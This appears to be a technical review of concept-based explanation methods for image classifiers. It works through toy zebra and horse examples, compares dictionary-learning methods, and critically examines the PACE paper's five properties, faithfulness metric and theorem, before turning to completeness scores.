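# Faithfulness, stability, sparsity, multi-level structure and parsimony in concept explanations of neural classifiers

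## What a concept explanation is and what has been asked of it

A concept explanation accounts for a neural network's output using concepts that people already have words for, such as "stripes" or "orange beak", instead of pixels. Most work on the subject concerns image classifiers, networks that take in a picture and return a score for each of a fixed set of classes. The older way to explain such a network is a heatmap, which marks the regions of the image that most influenced the score. Concept explanations were developed because a heatmap does not show what the network responded to in those regions. A bright spot on a zebra's flank, for example, could mean that the network responded to the stripes, the fur or the outline of the body.

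They can turn up things nobody would have guessed. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied their method, ACE, to a widely used image classifier and found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then looked through 50 of the basketball training images, and 48 had a jersey in them. A finding like that is only worth having if the explanation is right about the network, and researchers have disagreed about what being right involves and what else to demand. Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, a paper usually cited by the name of its method, PACE, asked for five properties:

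- faithfulness: the explanation agrees with what the classifier computes
- stability: it changes little when the image changes little
- sparsity: it uses few concepts for any one image
- multi-level structure: it covers the dataset, the image and the patch
- parsimony: it draws on few concepts overall

Other papers use several of these words for different measurements, so a method can pass one paper's test of stability and fail another's.

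### Encoder, head and concepts

An image classifier can be split into two parts. The encoder turns the image into a vector of numbers, the embedding, and the head turns the embedding into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, write the classifier as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the encoder and h is the head. The split can be made at different layers. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, prefer the last layer before the logits, because earlier layers respond more to edges and textures and because a later split leaves a simpler head to explain. Many networks keep a separate embedding for each patch, or small region, of the image until near the end, so concepts can be studied in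 a single patch as well as in the whole image.

A concept direction is a vector in embedding space that represents one concept. The working assumption is that the more stripes an image contains, the further its embedding extends along the "stripes" direction. A method's dictionary is the set of K directions it uses. Concept activation is how strongly a concept is present in a given image or patch, and concept importance is how much that concept counts towards a given class.

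Some methods find directions for concepts that people choose. In the earliest of them, TCAV, a user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, trains a linear classifier to tell their embeddings apart, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the concept's direction. Collecting the pictures is slow, and the user may overlook a relevant concept, such as jerseys. Later methods therefore look for directions in the embeddings without labels, and people name them afterwards by looking at the images or patches with the highest activations.

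For each class, the reader gets a set of activations and a set of importances. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) adds a surrogate, a function that computes a class prediction from the explanation alone, which can then be compared with the classifier's own prediction. The simplest surrogate multiplies each activation by its importance and adds up the results. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be this simple because it represents the calculation a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

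### A zebra, a horse and three concepts

A toy classifier makes these terms concrete. It knows two classes, zebra and horse, and its embeddings have three coordinates: s for stripes, m for mane and g for grass. The concept directions are simply the coordinate axes. The head is linear:

zebra logit = 4s + m + g

horse logit = 3m + g

One image has the embedding (0.8, 0.4, 0.1), and these three coordinates are the activations. The importances are 4, 1 and 1 for zebra, and 0, 3 and 1 for horse. The zebra logit is therefore 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 3.7, and the horse logit is 0 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.3. Applying softmax gives a probability of about 92% for zebra.

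Even here, importance can be misleading. Grass has an importance of 1 for both classes, so it raises both logits equally and doesn't affect which class is predicted. Mane has a positive importance for zebra, but more mane makes "zebra" less probable because it raises the horse logit three times as much.

The image's embedding is the average of four patch embeddings: two patches of striped flank at (1.6, 0, 0), one of mane at (0, 1.6, 0) and one of grass at (0, 0, 0.4). The image therefore contains three concepts, with only one in each patch. Because the head is linear, averaging the patches' logits gives the image's logit. The four zebra logits are 6.4, 6.4, 1.6 and 0.4, and their mean is again 3.7.

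Many real networks use this arrangement of averaging followed by one linear layer, and Zhang and colleagues chose their layer to exploit it. With such a head, a concept's importance for a class is the product of the concept direction and the head's weights for that class, so it is the same for every image. With a non-linear head, a concept's effect varies from image to image, so methods summarize the effect across images. For example, the TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images whose score for that class rises when one nudges the embedding in the concept's direction.

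### One formula behind most methods

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, and they rarely coincide with the coordinate axes. Most of the methods that search for them turn out to solve versions of one problem. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, separated the work into two steps, finding the concepts and then scoring their importance, and recast the finding step as dictionary learning, an established problem in signal processing. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, give the version used here. Stack the embeddings of n images or patches as the rows of a matrix A. Then look for two matrices, Z and D, that make

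‖A − ZDᵀ‖²

as small as possible, where the double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences over all entries. The columns of D are the concept directions, so D is the dictionary. Each row of Z is the code of one embedding, that is, its list of concept activations. The methods differ in what they allow Z and D to be.

| Method | Constraint | Consequence for one embedding |
|---|---|---|
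| k-means clustering (ACE) | each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | it belongs to exactly one concept |
| Principal component analysis, PCA (one form of ICE) | DᵀD = I, so the directions are perpendicular and of length 1 | activations can be negative |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation, NMF (CRAFT) | no negative entries in Z or D | it is a sum of parts, with nothing subtracted |
| Sparse autoencoder, SAE | a small network computes Z from A, with a cap on the non-zero entries | only a few concepts are active |

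The label "ICE" on the PCA row needs correcting. Zhang and colleagues tried k-means, PCA and NMF in their method, ICE. PCA reproduced the classifier's predictions best, with NMF close behind, but they chose NMF because people understood its concepts better. The k-means row is also an idealised version of ACE, which clusters the embeddings of image segments and then discards segments too far from their cluster.

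The four zebra patches show what the constraints do. With these patches as the rows of A and three concepts, k-means puts one cluster centre on the two flank patches, one on the mane patch and one on the grass patch, and rebuilds A perfectly. But it can represent the whole image, (0.8, 0.4, 0.1), with only one centre. The nearest is the stripes centre at (1.6, 0, 0), so mane and grass are lost and the logits become 6.4 and 0 instead of 3.7 and 1.3. Fel and colleagues (2023) identify this inability to express a combination of concepts as the weakness of k-means.

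PCA has the opposite problem, because any three perpendicular directions reconstruct three-dimensional embeddings exactly. Requiring perpendicular directions therefore gives no reason to prefer "stripes", "mane" and "grass" to "stripes plus mane", "stripes minus mane" and "grass". In practice, PCA chooses directions in order of how much the data vary along them, so it may miss a concept that varies little, such as a dog's head when every dog picture contains one.

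NMF rules out "stripes minus mane" because it allows no negative values. In the toy case, it also makes the three axes the only exact solution, apart from their order and scale, because a patch of pure stripes can only be a non-negative sum of directions that themselves contain only stripes, and the same holds for mane and grass. Real embeddings seldom meet these conditions. On ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Fel and colleagues measured the relative reconstruction error in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50 network at 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. NMF was slightly less accurate than PCA, but its concepts add together like parts.

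An SAE scales because it replaces the search for Z with a single linear layer followed by a non-linear function, and because it can learn in batches like any other neural network. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues tested four large vision models and found that SAEs rebuilt embeddings more accurately than NMF-style methods at the same sparsity. The cap on active concepts still discards information. With the three axes as its dictionary and room for one active concept, an SAE would keep the 0.8 for stripes and drop the rest of the zebra image, leaving logits of 3.2 and 0.

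None of these four constraints involves the head, so a dictionary can describe the embeddings well but the decision badly. An error of 0.1 in the stripes coordinate adds as much to the quantity that the methods minimise as the same error in the grass coordinate. But the stripes error shifts the gap between the zebra and horse logits by 0.4, while the grass error does not shift it at all. Bhusal and colleagues point out more generally that a tiny reconstruction error does not by itself limit how far the predicted probabilities can move, because the head may amplify it.

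### Explaining a finished model, or building one that explains itself

All the methods in the table are post-hoc, meaning that they fit an explanation to a trained classifier without changing it. The alternative is to design the classifier so that its prediction passes through concepts. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts concepts and then computes the class from those predictions alone. If an engineer had trained the toy network to output "stripes", "mane" and "grass" from labelled pictures, with the weights 4, 1, 1 and 0, 3, 1 in its last step, it would be a bottleneck model and its explanation could be read directly from that step.

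Whether that is the better route depends partly on whether it makes the model perform worse. Kumar and Ahuja note that merging the explanation with the model removes the need to check one against the other, but that such models often perform worse than ordinary ones. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) reported that a design whose concept weights vary with the input performed on a par with ordinary networks, though on fairly small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They also conceded that for a model that already exists, a post-hoc explanation may be the only option. *FaCT* (2025) presents a built-in design that breaks every logit down into contributions from concepts shared across classes, but warns that this does not guarantee that a person can interpret the concepts.

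*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that bottleneck models, like SAEs, learn a dictionary of directions with non-negative activations. Bottleneck models are trained to match concepts that people chose and to predict the correct class labels, while SAEs are trained to reconstruct embeddings accurately. This difference matters because, as Rocchi and colleagues stress, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings about equally well, and reconstruction error does not show which of them is meaningful.

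### The lists before and after 2024

Since low reconstruction error is not enough, researchers have listed other requirements. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked that explanations be explicit (immediate and understandable), faithful and stable. They also wanted the concepts themselves to preserve the relevant information, overlap little, represent any input using only a few of them, and have a meaning people can understand. Their formal definition of a self-explaining model adds that the total number of concepts should be small. Sparsity and parsimony were therefore both present in 2018, though not as main requirements.

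A year later, Ghorbani and colleagues took a different approach and proposed three properties. A good concept should be meaningful on its own, and its examples should resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts. To test this, they asked thirty participants to find the odd one out among six images. Participants succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled ones. The third property, importance, holds when the concept is necessary for correctly predicting a class's images. Ghorbani and colleagues stated that they did not consider the list complete.

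In *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked for faithfulness, causality and explainability in concept explanations of text classifiers. They illustrated the need for causality with a film review that calls the film "a hot mess". An explanation might pick out "weather" as a concept because "hot" often accompanies "mess", but removing "weather" would not change the prediction.

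Papers since PACE have used different lists of properties. Bhusal and colleagues ask for only two, high faithfulness and low complexity, and measure complexity by how far a few concepts dominate the importance scores. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations of all kinds and identified seven properties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, calls for explanations that are faithful, legible and broad enough to hold beyond the examples that suggested them. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses an older list by Swartout and Moore and treats stability under small changes to the input as part of faithfulness.

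| Source | Properties | Overlap with PACE's five |
|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018 | explicitness, faithfulness, stability; also few concepts | faithfulness, stability, sparsity, parsimony |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019 | meaningfulness, coherency, importance | faithfulness, loosely, through importance |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | fidelity, interpretability | faithfulness |
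| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | faithfulness, causality, explainability | faithfulness |
| Bhusal and colleagues, 2025 | high faithfulness, low complexity | faithfulness, and a form of sparsity |
| Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025 | parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency, efficiency | faithfulness, stability, sparsity |
| *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026 | faithfulness, legibility, coverage | faithfulness |
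| *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, 2026 | faithfulness, understandability, sufficiency, low overhead, efficiency | faithfulness, with stability inside it |

Faithfulness, or fidelity, is always asked of concept explanations, but there is no agreed test for it. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measurements in their review into 41 groups, 18 of which directly target fidelity. They found published use with concept explanations for only 6 of the 41, although they think 22 could apply. Stability and some form of brevity also come up repeatedly, under varying names. Dembinsky and colleagues split stability into continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations) and consistency (the same input gets the same explanation each time). In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues instead used "stability" to mean that a method finds the same dictionary in different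 subsets of the data.

No other list in the table includes multi-level structure, although earlier methods had levels. ACE cuts images into segments at three resolutions to catch textures, parts and whole objects, and ICE explains both single images and whole classes. Dembinsky and colleagues use the difference between explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model to classify methods, but do not credit a method for doing both. Only the 2018 paper also includes parsimony in PACE's sense, which is a small dictionary. In the review, "parsimony" means that the explanation shown to the reader is short, which is closer to what PACE calls sparsity.

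PACE's five properties, in turn, leave out a requirement that almost every other list includes, that people understand the concepts or find them sensible. Wang and colleagues do, however, defend parsimony partly as a way to spare the reader effort. There is a decent argument for leaving this requirement out of any test of whether an explanation is right. When Bhusal and colleagues compared explanations of a network's "rabbit" class, CRAFT ranked the head as the top concept, while their own method ranked the body fur first. Most people would name the head, but on Bhusal and colleagues' measurements the explanation that put fur first was more faithful.

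## The five properties as one specification: the PACE paper

Wang and colleagues presented PACE at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 as a way to explain vision transformers (ViTs), image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and repeatedly update each patch's embedding using the others. Attention weights set how much each patch contributes. They argued that existing concept methods did not fully suit transformers and did not connect explanations across the dataset, image and patch levels. They also argued that methods were hard to compare fairly because researchers tended to judge concepts by asking people how useful they found them, or with limited measurements.

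Wang and colleagues offer the five properties as a common standard and give a separate reason for each. Faithful concepts carry the information needed to predict the label, and stable ones are robust to perturbations. They want sparsity because a single prediction usually involves few concepts, several levels because these make the explanation more comprehensive, and parsimony because redundant concepts waste the reader's effort. One reason to require all five together, which they do not give, is that each is easy to achieve alone. An explainer that returned the same list of numbers for every picture would be perfectly stable, and one that copied out the ViT's whole embedding would be faithful but far too long to read. Their results include less extreme cases, such as Saliency, an older method that averaged 0.64 for faithfulness and 0.00 for sparsity, and LIME, another older method, which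 averaged 0.16 and 0.55.

### The definitions

PACE explains an image with variables at three levels. The image as a whole has a list θ of K concept activations that add up to 1, and each patch j has a similar list, φ_j. Across the dataset, each concept k has a mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ_k, which describe where its patches lie in embedding space. Definition 3.1 of the paper states the five properties in terms of these variables.

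| Property | Measurement | Part of PACE that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | accuracy of a logistic regression that predicts the ViT's class from θ | a term for the predicted label |
| Stability | ‖θ − θ′‖ / ‖θ‖, where θ′ explains an altered copy of the image (lower is better) | a term that compares the image with its copy |
| Sparsity | share of the K entries of θ that are smaller than 0.1/K | a Dirichlet prior on θ |
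| Multi-level structure | presence of μ_k and Σ_k for the dataset, θ for the image and φ_j for the patch | the layered design of the model |
| Parsimony | K itself (lower is better) | freedom to choose K |

The zebra picture has two flank patches, one of mane and one of grass. If every patch counts equally, θ is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for stripes, mane and grass. If a change of colour makes one flank patch look like mane, θ′ is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The difference between θ and θ′ has length 0.35 and θ has length 0.61, so the stability score is their ratio, 0.58. Sparsity is zero because all three entries exceed 0.1/3. A picture of a horse on grass, with no stripes, would have a sparsity of one third.

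Kumar and Ahuja point out that any measure of faithfulness combines a surrogate with a metric for comparing the surrogate's output with the classifier's. Here the surrogate is a logistic regression that Wang and colleagues fit to the explanations of the training images, and the metric is how often it picks the ViT's class on the test images. A high score means that θ contains enough information to predict the ViT's class, but the ViT may not have used those concepts. For the black-footed albatross, PACE's three main concepts were an ocean background, brown feathers and long wings, and Wang and colleagues describe all three as crucial for classifying the bird. But if most albatross photographs show the sea, the share of ocean patches will predict "albatross" even for a ViT that ignores the water.

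### How the model works

PACE adapts the topic model, a statistical tool for collections of text that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each word as a draw from one of them. PACE replaces documents with images, words with patches, and topics with concepts. In *Supervised Topic Models*, Blei and McAuliffe (2010) built a closely related model for labelled documents, such as film reviews with star ratings. They worried that an ordinary topic model might sort film reviews by genre, which is little help in predicting the rating. The methods that only reconstruct embeddings have the same weakness. PACE addresses it by including the ViT's predicted label in the data that the concepts must explain.

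A concept in PACE is a region of embedding space instead of a direction. More exactly, it is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with its centre at μ_k and its spread given by Σ_k. The model assumes that the data arose in four steps:

1. For each image, draw the mixture θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. With a small parameter α, most of these lists are concentrated on a few entries.
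2. For each patch, draw one concept from θ, then draw the patch's embedding from that concept's Gaussian.
3. Draw the ViT's predicted label. Each concept has a weight η for each class, and a softmax over the weighted concept shares gives the probabilities.
4. For an image and an altered copy, draw a yes-or-no variable that records whether they match. A "yes" is more likely when their concept shares overlap more than the image's shares overlap with those of other images.

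In the second step, PACE weights each patch by the attention that the ViT's last layer gives it when summarizing the image. It treats this attention as a count, so a patch with attention 0.2 counts as 0.2J patches, where J is the number of patches. Suppose the attention weights in the zebra picture are 0.35 for each flank patch, 0.2 for the mane and 0.1 for the grass. Each flank patch then counts as 1.4 patches and the grass as 0.4, and θ is about (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), ignoring the Dirichlet prior. Unlike in the linear toy model, faint stripes count as much as bold ones once PACE has assigned the patch to "stripes", because these numbers are shares of attention.

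To explain an image, PACE runs the four steps in reverse and asks which concepts probably produced the embeddings, the label and the match. Nobody can compute the exact answer, so PACE approximates it by maximising a quantity known as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It has three parts:

L = L_e + L_f + L_s

L_e is high when the concepts account well for the embeddings, L_f when they predict the ViT's label, and L_s when an image and its copy have similar concepts that differ from those of other images. L_s is a contrastive term, borrowed from a method of training networks to recognise two altered versions of one picture. It rules out giving every image the same explanation, which would score well on stability alone.

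PACE alternates between two updates. The first sets each φ_j based on the label, the copy, how close the patch's embedding is to each concept's centre, and how common each concept is in the image. The second adds up the φ_j, weighted by attention, to get θ. During training PACE also re-estimates μ_k and Σ_k as weighted averages over all the patches. On test images it keeps the concepts fixed and infers only θ and the φ_j.

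### The results

Wang and colleagues tested PACE on ViT-Base, which has 768-dimensional embeddings, using four datasets. They made the first, Color, which consists of 2,000 blurry images with black backgrounds. Images in one class contain red and yellow, and those in the other contain green and blue. The other three datasets are photographs of 102 kinds of flower (Flower), 196 models of car (Cars) and 200 species of bird (CUB).

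Of the five baselines, only CRAFT finds concepts. The other four, SHAP, LIME, Saliency and AGI, score the importance of input features, so Wang and colleagues adapted them by treating their scores for the 768 embedding coordinates as activations of "quasi-concepts". Because SHAP and LIME results vary between runs, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 runs of SHAP and 10 of LIME. The table gives each method's scores by dataset.

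| Property | Dataset | PACE | CRAFT | Saliency | AGI | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | Color | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness | Flower | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Faithfulness | Cars | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Faithfulness | CUB | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Stability (lower is better) | Color | 0.20 | 4.49 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 4.39 | 1.50 |
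| Stability | Flower | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| Stability | Cars | 0.05 | 1.76 | 0.43 | 1.83 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| Stability | CUB | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 2.53 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | Color | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Sparsity | Flower | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Sparsity | Cars | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sparsity | CUB | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
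| Multi-level structure | all four | Full | Partial | No | No | No | No |
| Parsimony (K, lower is better) | all four | 100 | 100 | 768 | 768 | 768 | 768 |

PACE had the best average on all three numerical scores: 0.72 for faithfulness, 0.11 for stability and 0.64 for sparsity. It led in stability on every dataset. Its lead in faithfulness comes from Flower and CUB, because Saliency matched it on Cars and both Saliency and AGI matched it on Color.

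The sparsity average depends heavily on the synthetic dataset. LIME was sparser on Flower and Cars, and over the three photographic datasets the two methods are nearly equal, at 0.54 for LIME and 0.53 for PACE. The scores are also fractions of different totals. On Flower, PACE left 52 of its 100 concepts above the threshold, and LIME left about 353 of its 768 coordinates. A reader would have less to go through with PACE, though 52 concepts is still a lot for one image.

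CRAFT's near-zero faithfulness on the photographs is about what guessing would achieve with 100 to 200 classes. This is odd for a serious method, and probably has to do with CRAFT learning a separate dictionary for each class, so that the same position in θ means different things for different images.

Wang and colleagues call 0.50 on Cars "already very high" for 196 classes. It is about a hundred times better than guessing, but the surrogate still disagrees with the ViT on half the test images. Wang and colleagues suggest that a non-linear surrogate might do better. A logistic regression on the ViT's own 768-coordinate summary of the image would have been a more useful comparison. The head of a ViT is normally a single linear layer, so that regression should recover nearly all the ViT's labels, and the difference between its score and 0.50 would show how much information PACE loses by reducing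 the summary to 100 concepts.

There are two reasons to discount some of PACE's lead in stability, neither of which Wang and colleagues discuss. First, PACE trains on the same kind of image alterations that the test uses, and the baselines do not, so its scores may not carry over to other alterations. Second, PACE's activations always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues rescaled the other methods' activations to do the same before measuring sparsity, but they mention no such step for stability. If they left it out, an alteration that doubled all of CRAFT's activations without changing their proportions would have given CRAFT a score of 1.0, whereas with rescaling it would have received a perfect score of 0.

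### The predicted label as an input

A larger doubt concerns faithfulness. The score measures how well one can recover the ViT's predicted label from θ, but PACE uses that label to compute θ, on test images as well as training images. In the update for φ_j, the label multiplies the weight of concept k by

exp[(η_ŷ,k − Σ_n p_n η_n,k) / J]

where ŷ is the class that the ViT predicted and p_n is the probability that PACE's own label model currently gives to class n. If "stripes" has a larger weight for zebra than for the average class, then entering "zebra" as the predicted label pushes every patch of the picture slightly towards "stripes". Some of the agreement between θ and the label may come from this push.

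In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in L2X, a method that trains one network to select the important pixels of an image and a second to classify the image from those pixels alone. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel per image, although one pixel does not contain enough information to identify a digit. The first network had classified the image itself and encoded its answer in the pixel's position, and the second had learned the code. Jethani and colleagues propose evaluating selections with a network that cannot learn such a code because it is trained on randomly chosen pixels. PACE's logistic regression lacks this protection because Wang and colleagues fit it to PACE's own explanations.

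An explanation that only encoded the predicted label would also score very well. With K = 100, θ could have a 1 in the position reserved for the predicted class and 0 everywhere else. On Color, this would score 1.00 for faithfulness and 0.99 for sparsity, and its stability score would be a perfect 0 whenever the altered copy kept the same predicted class. PACE scored 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.97 for sparsity and 0.20 for stability. With more than 100 classes, each class could be encoded by a pair of positions instead. PACE does not do this, since its concepts also have to account for the embeddings, but the three scores would not distinguish it from a method that did.

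How much the label affects PACE's explanations depends on the size of the η weights, which Wang and colleagues do not report. The proof of their theorem assumes that each weight lies between −1 and 1. If training kept the weights in that range, the term in round brackets above would lie between −2 and 2, and with 197 patches the label could change the odds between two concepts by a factor of at most e^(4/197), or about 2%. Repeating the update might amplify this small effect. Without the limit, the effect could be large. If the term were 200 higher for one concept than for another, the odds would change by a factor of 2.8. These are estimates from the published formula, not measurements.

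PACE's use of the label can be defended. The predicted label is a function of the image, so it adds only what one could get by running the ViT. Some baselines also need a class as input. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) classifies SHAP and LIME as class-dependent and shows that such methods can make the chosen class look more likely than it is, because they give low scores to features that count against it. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission to hospital, but leaving out "denies" from "denies chest pain" raises the apparent chance to 80%. The ranking of the methods may therefore be fairer than their scores.

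A simple experiment could settle the issue. Blei and McAuliffe use labels to fit their topics, but when they predict the label of a new document, they remove the label terms and infer its topics from the words alone. On film reviews, their model still accounted for 43.2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 42.6% for a standard regression on the words, and it beat a regression on topics found without labels. Wang and colleagues could do the same with PACE by keeping the label in training, dropping it from the update on test images, and measuring faithfulness again, but they do not report doing so.

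The altered copy raises a similar question about stability. The update for φ_j includes the copy's concepts, so the explanations of an image and its copy may be similar partly because PACE used one to compute the other. It is unclear how far this happened on the test images, because an appendix lists the copy's embeddings among PACE's inputs but then omits them from the formula for θ. The stability terms in the printed update are also the same for every concept, so they would cancel when the entries of φ_j are rescaled to add up to 1. Differentiating L_s gives a separate value for each concept, which is presumably what the formula should contain. With the limits assumed in the proof, those values would change the odds between two concepts by only about 1%. If so, most of PACE's stability comes from something else, such as concepts broad enough that a slightly altered patch stays in the same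 one.

### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues support their design with a theorem about mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. Writing φ for the patch explanations of an image, φ′ for those of its copy and e for the image's patch embeddings, the theorem states that

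L ≤ I(e; θ, φ) + I(ŷ; φ) + I(φ; φ′) + C

where C is a constant. They conclude that maximising L is equivalent to maximising the sum of the three mutual informations, and so makes explanations more informative, faithful and stable.

The inequality only makes L − C a lower bound on the sum, so raising L raises the bound but not necessarily the sum. It also doesn't determine which of the sum's three terms has to grow. PACE could increase L by describing the embeddings better while I(ŷ; φ), the term that concerns faithfulness, decreased.

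A lower bound can still be informative if the constant is known. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) reviews the standard bound of this kind. Applied to labels, the mutual information is at least the entropy of the labels, which is their uncertainty before seeing the explanation, plus the average log-probability that a model gives to the right label. Suppose zebras and horses are equally common, so the entropy is ln 2 = 0.69, and the label model always gives the ViT's answer a probability of 92%. The average log-probability is then ln 0.92 = −0.08, so the explanation must carry at least 0.61 out of a possible 0.69.

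The proof in the PACE paper does not establish this much for faithfulness. It first replaces L_f with a larger quantity that always equals 1, then bounds this by I(ŷ; φ) plus an unspecified constant. For that step to hold for every explanation, the constant must be at least 1. In the zebra example this gives a floor of −0.08 − 1 = −1.08, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. Because L_f is the logarithm of a probability, it never exceeds zero, so L_f ≤ I(ŷ; φ) holds even for explanations that have nothing to do with the label. The standard result would repair this part of the theorem.

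The proof requires every η weight to be between −1 and 1, which creates another problem. With 102 flower classes, this limit means PACE's label model can never give any class a probability above 7%. The proof therefore can't apply to a label model that is sometimes confident. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this either, but it follows from their formulas.

The part of the theorem about embeddings is sounder. It follows the standard form, and its constant, the entropy of the embeddings, is fixed because PACE leaves the ViT unchanged. That entropy is usually unknown, so the bound cannot be given as a number, but Poole and colleagues note that one can still compare how much information two representations carry about the same data. The stability part has the same defect as the faithfulness part. Poole and colleagues prove a valid bound for a closely related contrastive term, but their denominator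 includes the matching pair and PACE's does not, so their proof does not apply to PACE as it stands. Their bound also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of examples compared.

Even with a repaired theorem, the case for PACE would depend on its experiments, because neither high mutual information nor a high L guarantees good concepts. The mutual information between the label and the explanation is equally high whether the explainer copied the label into the explanation or found concepts that determine the label. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) showed in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* that models with identical values of an objective like L can differ in measured performance and in the kind of thing they learn.

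### Levels and parsimony by design

The remaining two properties leave little to test, because a method's designer decides them in advance. Definition 3.1 requires a mean and a covariance for each concept, which are the parameters of PACE's own Gaussians. The entries "No", "Partial" and "Full" record which kinds of output a method produces. Wang and colleagues gave CRAFT "Partial" because they think it has no dataset level, which is disputable.

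The evidence for the quality of PACE's levels consists of examples. On Color, the patches nearest to the centres of PACE's top four concepts matched the four colours, and a mostly blue picture with some green got high activations for blue and green. In a photograph of a purple pincushion flower, PACE assigned a patch of stem and leaves to a green concept and a petal patch to a concept of other pincushion petals. These results are sensible, but Wang and colleagues chose the examples and did not measure how often the levels fit together this well.

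The choice of K determines parsimony. Wang and colleagues set K to 100 for both PACE and CRAFT, following earlier work. They say that in preliminary runs smaller values missed significant concepts and larger ones produced redundancy, but they give no figures. They acknowledge the fixed number as a limitation. The 768 for the other methods is the length of the embedding, so comparing it with 100 does not compare two dictionaries. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) nevertheless lists parsimony among the concerns that PACE addresses.

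Color was the obvious dataset for trying a smaller K, since it has only four colours and a black background. Wang and colleagues still used 100 concepts, although their definition of parsimony asks for the minimal number. A smaller K would have lowered PACE's sparsity score. The score of 0.97 means that about three of the 100 concepts are active in a typical image, and three active concepts out of five would score only 0.40.

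## Faithfulness tested after the fact: prediction, deletion and reconstruction

PACE uses logistic regression to test whether the concept activations hold enough information to predict the classifier's output. Other researchers remove an explanation's highest-ranked concepts and check whether the prediction changes. A third approach applies a fixed rule to the activations and importances shown to the reader, then compares the result with the classifier's logits. Kumar and Ahuja looked at seven earlier methods and found that each had its own measure of faithfulness and that nobody had compared these measures.

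### Prediction from the concepts

The best-known prediction test is the completeness score from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019). Yeh and colleagues worried that ten concepts might each look important but together leave most of the decision unexplained. Their example is a classifier with m yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are present. All m features together determine the output, but someone who knows only m − 1 of them can only guess it. A TCAV score would probably miss this, because it is based on the slope of the output along one concept at a time.

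Completeness puts a number on how sufficient a set of concepts is:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance)

To measure accuracy from the concepts, one trains a function g that turns the activations back into an embedding and passes it to the classifier's own head. The definition uses the best possible g, but in their experiments Yeh and colleagues used a small network with 500 hidden units. With two equally common classes, if the classifier's accuracy is 90% and accuracy from the concepts is 80%, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

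Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts by maximising a version of this score plus a term that keeps the patches nearest to each concept similar to one another. Their importance score, ConceptSHAP, is a concept's average contribution to completeness over all possible orders of adding the concepts.

This test works with any head, linear or not, without feeding the classifier artificial images. Using the classifier's own head also ties the score to the model, which PACE's free-standing regression doesn't do.

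Oddly, the formula measures accuracy against the true labels. Suppose the classifier and the rebuilt version are each right on 80% of images. Completeness is then 1, but if their errors don't overlap, they agree on only 60% of images. PACE avoids this by predicting the classifier's own label.

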